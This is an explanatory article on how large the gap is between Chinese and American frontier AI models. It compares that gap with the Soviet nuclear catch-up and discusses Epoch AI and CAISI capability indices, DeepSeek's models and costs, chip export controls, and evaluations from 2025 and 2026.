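# The US–China gap in frontier AI compared with the Soviet Union's four-year nuclear catch-up

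## What does it mean to say that China is months behind?

Chinese companies' AI models trail the best American ones, by several months according to most published estimates. The Soviet Union once trailed the United States in nuclear weapons by about four years. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The Soviet Union exploded its first 49.5 months later, on 29 August 1949, after a programme that drew on both espionage and Soviet physics. The period between the two tests, when only the United States had built and tested the weapon, is called the American atomic monopoly.

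People compare the two figures because a country could use a temporary lead to propose international rules on the technology, along with the bodies and inspections that make such rules work (a regime, for short). It would want to do this before its rival has the same capability, and the time it has to do so is the leader's window. If the window was four years for nuclear weapons and is about seven months for AI, then AI negotiators have roughly a seventh of the time.

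That inference is only as reliable as the number of months, which is much less well defined than the Soviet Union's four years. The German broadcaster DW wrote in 2026 that China had gone from being up to five years behind in top-tier AI to lagging by "just a few months". Atomic tests have dates, but a level of AI capability can be dated only after somebody has chosen the benchmarks, turned the results into a score and decided when two scores count as equal.

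### Frontier, benchmark, index

The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given date, counting only those released to the public unless otherwise specified. Companies have their own models earlier than anyone else. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's staff could use a model named Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it, though possibly in a different version.

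Some AI models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Others are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download and run the model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the frontier American ones are closed. The gap between the two countries therefore looks a lot like the gap between closed and open models, and writers sometimes use one as a stand-in for the other.

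A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Any single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because most models fail nearly every task when it is new, and a year or two later the best ones get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better.

A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its statistics come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. As scaling01 explains, the method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two. The first is its difficulty: the capability at which a model would score 50%. The second is its slope: how sharply scores rise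 as capability passes that point. In the usual form of such a model,

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

and a computer searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the observed scores at once. Anthropic uses an index of the same type. On its scale the difficulty of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is slightly below 130. The fitted capability of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, implies a score a little under 50% on that test, and the model in fact got 50.4%. (The US government's evaluators fit scores in a way of their own.)

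The index can compare two models that haven't taken the same tests, but its unit is arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scales every other score to those two. A nine-point lead means little to anyone who doesn't work with the index, which is one reason people convert it into months.

### Looking back and looking forward

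"The gap" could reasonably mean either of two intervals. The lag is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. scaling01 points out that people usually mean the lag, and that the catch-up time has to be forecast. Measuring the lag requires only past scores, while forecasting the catch-up time requires assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself will speed up research.

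The lag and the catch-up time are equal if both countries advance at the same steady speed. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is the gap divided by the leader's speed. The catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. If the gap is 9 points and the leader gains 15 points a year, the lag is 7.2 months. A follower who also gains 15 points a year needs 7.2 months to reach the leader's current level, but one who gains 10 needs almost 11. China could therefore be seven months behind and need more or less than seven months to reach the current US level, although readers often treat the two figures as the same.

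### How Epoch AI counts the months

The most cited figure for the lag is that of Epoch AI, whose procedure goes as follows.

1. For each country, list the models that had the highest ECI score of any model from that country when they came out. The data begin in January 2023.
2. Drop the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B from the Chinese start-up Baichuan, since neither was likely to be at the true frontier.
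3. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model available.
4. Find the last time the leading American model scored the same or worse, and count the time that has passed since then. Scores within one point of each other count as the same.

The lag averaged seven months over all the days from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four months to 14. The 14-month lag was between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates Luke Emberson's analysis to 2 January 2026.

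On 31 December 2025, for example, the highest Chinese score in Epoch's table was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American model in March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a lower score of 144.0. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. That is 1.5 points above Qwen3-Max, too large a difference to count as equal, so the American frontier passed the Chinese level on 16 April. The gap at the end of the year was therefore 259 days, or about 8.5 months.

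The figure would have been quite different a few months earlier. Plotted day by day, the lag forms a sawtooth line. It grows by one day for each day without a new Chinese record, because the date on which the Americans passed the best Chinese score is one day further in the past. It drops when a Chinese company releases a better model, because the Americans passed the new score more recently than the old one. New American models raise the frontier, and with it the catch-up time, but they do not affect the lag on the day they appear, because they cannot change the date on which the frontier passed the old Chinese score. A lag that persists because both sides keep advancing is called a rolling lag.

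On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.26, just below Qwen3-Max. Counting from o3's release, the lag that day was 100 days, or 3.3 months. No Chinese developer improved on that score by more than a few hundredths of a point for the rest of the year, so the lag grew from 3.3 months to 8.5. The July and December figures therefore describe practically the same Chinese capability.

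A lag of 3.3 months is below the minimum of four that Epoch published. The difference seems to come from which American model's release the lag is counted from. American scores rise in steps, and a Chinese score nearly always falls between two of them. Counting from the release of the American model with the next-higher score gives a shorter lag than counting from the one with the next-lower score. Epoch's wording, read literally, refers to the higher-scoring model, but its minimum fits the lower-scoring one, because Alibaba's July model came exactly four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released on 25 March.

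The choice of which US model to count from matters for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.3. OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.3, had come out 34 days earlier, and o1-mini, which scored 136.4, more than four months earlier. The smallest lag since 2023 is therefore about one month if counted from o1 and about four if counted from o1-mini. Counting from the higher-scoring model would also bring the mean lag below seven months. The choice matters less for the end of 2025, when the lag is 8.5 months counted from o3 and 9.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

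### From points to months

The gap on the same day can also be converted into months by dividing the difference in scores by the yearly rate of progress. The best American score at the end of 2025 was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 8.7 points above Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). A trend line starting in April 2024 rises by about 15 points a year. At those rates, 8.7 points correspond to between 7 and 7.5 months.

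Counting days therefore gives a lag of 8.5 months, while the conversion gives at most 7.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from a period when the American frontier did not advance. The frontier passed 145.3 on 16 April and reached 154.0 on 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That took 7.1 months, at a pace of 14.7 points a year, which is in line with the trend. In this set of scores, no American model beat Gemini 3 Pro in the remaining six weeks of the year, so the lag in months kept growing while the gap in points stayed at 8.7.

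The conversion treats the frontier as rising steadily, while the count of days treats it as rising in steps. scaling01 prefers to fit a straight line to each country's record models, because this avoids having to choose between the step above and the step below and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. However, a straight line hides any real break in the trend.

The trend has also broken at least once. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the period behind the 14-month maximum, the top American score rose only from 126.2 (GPT-4) to 128.8 (GPT-4o) on Epoch's later scores. A 14-month lag then amounted to less than three points, while an 8.5-month lag at the end of 2025 amounted to almost nine. China's lag had become shorter in months but considerably larger in points. Both measures are valid, but points better show how different the two countries' best models are.

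Converting points to months can also overstate the lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 points. At the trend rate of 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points would be 6.4 to 6.9 months. The difference is probably partly because the top score had been rising faster than the trend, at nearly 19 points a year between mid-November 2025 and early March 2026.

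### How firm is the figure for one day?

The estimate of the lag at the end of 2025 is not very firm. Few benchmark results were available for Qwen3-Max, so Epoch gives it a range of 139.8 to 153.2. A score at the lower end would hardly change the lag, since Alibaba's July model already stood at 145.26. A score at the upper end would put Qwen3-Max within one point of Gemini 3 Pro and reduce the lag on the last day of 2025 to zero. Nobody believes that the lag was zero, but the data on Qwen3-Max do not rule it out.

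The scores also change retroactively, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In the later edition, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 is DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than Qwen3-Max. The table below repeats the calculation for 31 December 2025 with both sets of scores. Both columns measure the gap from the release of the American model that scores just above the best Chinese one.

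| | Scores in the January 2026 analysis | Re-estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 |
| American model that first passed it | o3, 16 April 2025 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 |
| Lag, counted in days | 8.5 months | 6.7 months |
| Best American model | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 |
| Distance in points | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Distance converted at 14 to 15 points a year | 7.0 to 7.5 months | 6.9 to 7.4 months |

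On the new scores, the count of days fell by almost two months, although none of the models had changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 is now close enough to o3 to count as its equal, so the count starts with the next American model that is clearly better, o3-pro. Its lead exceeds the one-point tolerance by only 0.04 points. Had it fallen just short, the count would have started with GPT-5 on 7 August and the lag would have been 4.8 months. The converted figure barely moved, so the conversion is steadier for a single date, but it is worse for a history going back to 2023 because no single rate of progress fits the whole period.

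On 31 December 2025, forecasters could only predict the catch-up time, but it can now be calculated from the re-estimated scores. The first Chinese model to match GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1 was Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and which scored 157.3. The catch-up time from the end of 2025 was therefore 6.5 months, compared with a lag of 6.7 months on the same scores.

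## How large was the gap before 2025, and what did DeepSeek change?

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves that people in his industry often put the gap with the United States at one or two years. In the interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says the real gap is between originality and imitation, and he expects China to remain a follower until that changes. DW later claimed that China had once been up to five years behind, a much larger gap than the one Liang cited.

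Liang also estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, for a total of four times as much. How long a delay this amounts to depends on how fast the cost of a given capability falls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it falls about fourfold a year, which would make the delay one year. An estimate his team published in 2020, which covered only better algorithms, was 1.68-fold a year, which would make the delay 2.7 years. Liang's figure of one or two years is similar.

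Access to chips was a problem as well as efficiency. Liang said that money had never held DeepSeek back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that no more than five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that train AI models. People in the industry commonly regarded 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which funds DeepSeek, was one of those companies.

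Epoch AI's scores for the period, which it calculated afterwards, are fairly consistent with what Liang said. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8. Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released that November, scores 117.3. The first Chinese model to roughly match GPT-4 was DeepSeek's V2, which scores 125.5. DeepSeek released it on 7 May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 and about two months before Liang's interview.

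The newer American models were not far ahead of V2, however. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released six days later, scores 128.5. "One or two years" fairly described how long China had taken to reach the level of GPT-4, but Alibaba matched GPT-4o in just over four months, in September 2024.

On some individual benchmarks the gap had almost disappeared by then. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that the American advantage on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 17.5% at the end of 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. On MMMU, which tests reasoning about images as well as text, it fell from 13.5% to 8.1%. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned against reading too much into such scores. He said AI is very good at learning to do well on any given test, and compared the problem to telling a gifted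 student from one who has studied hard for the entrance exam.

### From V2 to R1

DeepSeek made its name in China with low prices. According to ChinaTalk, its V2 model cost one yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words) to run, about one-seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices in response.

Much of the saving came from two features of the model's design. The first, multi-head latent attention, needs only 5 to 13% as much memory as the usual design to store the text the model has already processed. The second, a "mixture of experts", splits the model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token, so a very large model needs far less calculation than its size suggests.

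DeepSeek developed both ideas further in V3, which it released on 26 December 2024. V3 is a pretrained model, meaning it learned almost entirely by predicting the next token in a very large amount of text. R1, which followed on 20 January 2025, is V3 with a second stage of training. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems, and writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer. The training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had introduced its first model of this type, o1-preview, four months before R1.

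Amodei regards V3 as the real innovation and R1 as essentially a replication of o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. R1 came out about a month after the full version of o1. The two are 3 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about two and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

R1 had attractions besides its score. DeepSeek published the weights and charged very little for access. It also let users read the model's reasoning, while o1 showed only the final answer. Amodei suspects that showing the reasoning, which has nothing to do with capability, was one of the main reasons R1 drew attention.

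According to Amodei, DeepSeek could follow o1 so quickly because every company in early 2025 was still spending very little on the reinforcement-learning stage, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, as companies began to spend hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. If he was right, the lag would grow again during 2025.

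### What the $5.6 million paid for

The most quoted number about DeepSeek, a training cost of $5.6 million, is for V3 rather than R1. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that the company reported this cost in December 2024 for a model at the level of GPT-4. Many people compared the cost with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that frontier AI had become hundreds of times cheaper.

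The $5.6 million is the cost of training one model. It excludes the research, experiments and data that came before, which is why Bank of America called it "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. It also excludes the second stage of training that turned V3 into R1, although Amodei thinks this stage was probably very cheap.

The training figure also excludes the purchase of the chips. Amodei repeats a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and he estimates their cost at around $1 billion, roughly 180 times the training figure. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older A100s. The 50,000 figure is uncertain, as Amodei says. ChinaTalk gives a similar number, but its source is Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. If the report is right, DeepSeek had perhaps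 a third to a half as many chips as a major American developer.

The billions on the American side also cover more than the cost of one model. Amodei puts the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compares with V3, at a few tens of millions of dollars. That would make V3 perhaps five to ten times cheaper.

He then argues that a difference of this size was normal. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. V3 was also somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he counts as another factor of two. Together these make a factor of about eight, and eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is in the range he gives for Sonnet. By his reasoning, V3 was at best on the existing trend. A Chinese company was the first to reach the expected lower cost, which was new and which he considers geopolitically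 significant.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for tighter controls on chip exports a few weeks earlier. He also declines to give the exact cost of Sonnet, so nobody outside Anthropic can check his calculation. But his distinction between the cost of a training run and a company's budget does not depend on his interests or Sonnet's exact cost, and Bank of America made the same distinction.

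### The reaction

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in history for any company, according to Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector*. Fortune (2025) reported that the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also fell by more than 15%, and those of ASML, its Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, by nearly 8%. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* put the loss across American markets at $1 trillion. It says investors worried that Chinese AI was good and that DeepSeek was giving it away.

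Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". In his experience, when training becomes cheaper, AI companies spend the same money or more on a better model, because better models are worth so much to them, so they don't buy fewer chips. Events over the following year and a half mostly supported his view. The uproar soon faded, according to the Hindustan Times, and stock markets came to depend even more on the promise of AI.

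The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", as Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) noted. The comparison is loose, because the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, before the United States had put anything into orbit, whereas OpenAI had released o1 before DeepSeek released R1. The Soviet bomb of 1949 is a closer parallel, since it also repeated an American achievement sooner than many had expected.

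On the same Monday, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published a profile of Liang that reprinted his remark about originality and imitation (CGTN, 2025). The remark now looked more like a plan than a complaint. The government had also noticed him. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes a symposium where officials asked for his opinion on government policy, and where he looked conspicuously young among grey-haired academics and the heads of state-owned companies.

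In Washington the argument was mostly about chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and R1 seemed to show that the restrictions had failed. Brookings suggested that they might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to work more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been short of chips compared with American companies, so scarcity could not have been the main cause of its inventions.

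Liang's interview supports each side on one point. Six months before R1, he said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability out of limited resources, which is the motive Brookings describes. But he also called the bans the company's main problem, and efficient methods are not a substitute for chips if, as Amodei argues, a company with both will train a better model. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He thought that whether it stayed there would depend on how many more chips it could get.

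### Seven to ten months, or three to six

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. The range appears to come from the training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before the essay, in November and December 2024.

The gap is smaller when measured by release dates. Anthropic released Sonnet on 20 June 2024, six months before DeepSeek released V3. Training dates are arguably better for comparing what two companies can do, but outsiders rarely know them.

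The estimate also depends on whether V3 was as good as Sonnet. Amodei says that Sonnet was still well ahead on many tests, including real-world coding, which would make the lag longer than he estimates. Epoch AI's scores put V3 ahead, at 136.5, compared with 134.1 for even the improved Sonnet of October 2024. However, Epoch lists the same score for the original December version of V3 and a March 2025 update, so the score may overstate how good the original was.

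Amodei's figure applies to V3. R1's lag was about a month, counting from o1. DeepSeek released the two models within four weeks of each other, so in early 2025 one could reasonably have put China's lag at either one month or ten, depending on the model.

David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI and cryptocurrency policy, gave an estimate between the two. He told Fox Business in mid-2025 that the United States had been "only maybe three to six months ahead" in AI models since the launch of DeepSeek. He gave no method, but China's lag of three to four months when Alibaba released Qwen3 that July supports his estimate.

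Sacks limited the claim to models. He put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and TSMC several years ahead of SMIC, its Chinese counterpart in manufacturing. He said the American lead grows as one moves down the supply chain.

### The American government's tests

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to measure the gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its 28 May update, R1-0528, and V3.1 from 21 August) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other agencies so that no developer could have trained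 on them.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

In November, CAISI ran many of the same tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on the 6th. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* compares the models' scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the eight benchmarks.

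| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
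| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fewer than three points separate all six models. R1 scores almost as well as GPT-5 there, but it solves less than a quarter as many Cybench tasks. The 0.3% gap on the original MMLU in 2024 was probably also so small because the test had become too easy.

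Unlike the other tests, the cybersecurity and software tests require the model to act as an agent, taking many steps in a row, using tools and correcting its own mistakes. R1 was poor at this. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved more than twice as many of the software problems as R1 had, but it was still well behind the American models.

The gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. On Cybench, V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points but Claude Opus 4 by only 7, and it beat Opus 4 on the science and mathematics tests in the table. CAISI compared DeepSeek's best model with whichever American model did best on each test, so it measured DeepSeek's distance from the American industry as a whole, which is larger than its distance from any one company.

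CAISI also examined DeepSeek's reputation for low prices and found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the report's announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That fits the report's cybersecurity results, but not the three-point gap on general knowledge.

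NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Some of the results were better than modest. Kimi scored no higher than V3.1 on Cybench but gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, and it beat GPT-5 on another mathematics test, SMT 2025.

CAISI did not convert either set of results into months, but the release dates give a rough lower bound. Kimi still trailed Claude Opus 4 on all three agentic tests in the table. Anthropic had released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, five and a half months before Kimi, so China was at least that far behind on this type of task. Epoch AI's index, which covers a wider mix of tests, puts Kimi two points ahead of Opus 4 but still below o3, so the count of days on that index gives a lag of 6.7 months on the day of Kimi's release.

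Kimi outscored R1 on all eight of CAISI's benchmarks, but a month after release it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point. Public attention was a poor measure of Chinese capability in both January and November.

### Did the lag shrink for good?

The lag shrank in 2024, before most people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, and it stayed smaller. It shrank further with R1, but only temporarily. The table shows how long China took to match the main American records on Epoch AI's index. It uses the scores from January 2026 and again treats scores within one point as equal.

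| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (125.8) | 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) | 7 May 2024 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o (128.5) | 13 May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | 19 September 2024 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | 24 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) | 26 December 2024 | 7.1 |
| o1-mini (136.4) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) | 26 December 2024 | 3.4 |
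| o1 (142.3) | 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (141.8) | 28 May 2025 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0) | 25 March 2025 | Qwen3, July version (145.3) | 25 July 2025 | 4.0 |
| o3 (146.8) | 16 April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | | More than 8.5 |

After GPT-4, Chinese developers matched each of the next five models in three to seven months. R1 is not in the table because it was not the first Chinese model to reach any of these levels. V3 had already passed o1-mini, and R1 did not match o1 until its May update.

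The low in early 2025 is clearer when the gap is measured in points rather than months. The American lead grew from 3 points on the day of R1's release to 8.7 at the end of the year, as the best Chinese score rose by 6 points and the best American score by almost 12. The year-end lead was about the same as GPT-4's lead over Yi-34B in November 2023, but it equaled fewer months because American models were now improving faster.

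DeepSeek led the Chinese advance only until July 2025, when Alibaba overtook it. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 138.5 on the index, below both versions of R1, although CAISI considered it the best of the three. V3.2, released on 1 December, reached 144.6, still slightly below Alibaba's July model. DeepSeek's next large step, V4, came in 2026.

The finding that no Chinese model had caught up with o3 by the end of the year is uncertain, because V3.2 matches o3 on the re-estimated scores. On those scores, a Chinese model took 7.5 months to match o3, still longer than for any other model in the table except GPT-4. Amodei's forecast that the crossover point would soon pass therefore held for the rest of 2025. His explanation, that American companies pulled away by spending far more on reinforcement learning, is plausible but harder to confirm, because the companies do not publish what they spend on each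 stage of training.

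## How large has the gap been in 2026?

Estimates from 2026 put China between a few weeks and nine months behind the US. Most estimates based on measurements range from four to eight months, about the same as in 2025. The disagreement was greatest in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and several commentators declared that China had caught up.

### CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that the V4 Pro version was about eight months behind the frontier, but was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. In its 2025 evaluations of V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI had only compared scores. This time it also calculated a lag, using a method related to the one behind Epoch AI's index.

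CAISI's formula has no slope, unlike Epoch AI's, and gives the chance of success on a single task rather than the score on a whole benchmark:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))

Leaving out the slope means assuming that every task distinguishes equally well between strong and weak models. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field.

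The agency then converts capability into points, like chess ratings. A lead of 200 points means three times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times V4's odds on any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

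Twelve times the odds makes a large practical difference on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance. If V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance, and a user would hardly notice the difference. The percentages of tasks solved are therefore much closer on easy benchmarks than on hard ones.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
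|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
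| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beats Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, on four. The eight-month gap comes mostly from the other three benchmarks, where V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. Those three make up half of the total if CAISI's equal weighting of domains applies to these nine benchmarks, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each have only one test in the table.

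CAISI concludes that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If so, the American frontier gained around 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the odds of solving a task triple about every four months, so a lag of only eight months can mean a large difference in capability.

### DeepSeek's figures and the objections to CAISI's

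V4 did much better on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's data put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own scale, Opus 4.6 is about 200 points ahead of V4, which means it has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, a larger gap than its benchmark results suggested.

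The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected to CAISI's report, suggesting that CAISI, as a government body, probably has its own political agenda. It also objected that CAISI's chart seemed to show the gap widening, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed it staying roughly constant.

CAISI's report partly answers the charge of bias. The agency says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. This doesn't settle whether the weights are reasonable, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench, a private CAISI test. There may be less disagreement about whether the gap is widening than The Decoder thought, because CAISI says only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese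 one by roughly eight months, not that the lead is growing.

CAISI also reported good news for DeepSeek on cost. In 2025 it had found that an American model could match V3.1 for less money, but in 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model of similar ability and price.

### Epoch AI's four months

In May Epoch AI published a figure half as large, finding that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. People also quote this figure as an estimate of China's lag, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

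Epoch AI and CAISI found about the same gap between the best Chinese models and the frontier, but they differ over how many months it represents. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and CAISI rated V4 level with GPT-5 just after GPT-5.5 came out.

The four-month figure is also hard to reproduce from the scores Epoch AI publishes with it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, scores 148.2, nearly two points below GPT-5, which was then 5.7 months old. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6, nearly two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Epoch AI may have counted small shortfalls as matches, or calculated the average from an earlier edition of the scores. Either way, four months is probably a somewhat low estimate of the gap for Chinese models in early 2026.

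### GLM-5.2

The next Chinese advance was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company, formerly called Zhipu AI, in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar overall to GPT-5.2. CAISI did not give the lag in months, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. The lag was shorter on cybersecurity alone, where CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

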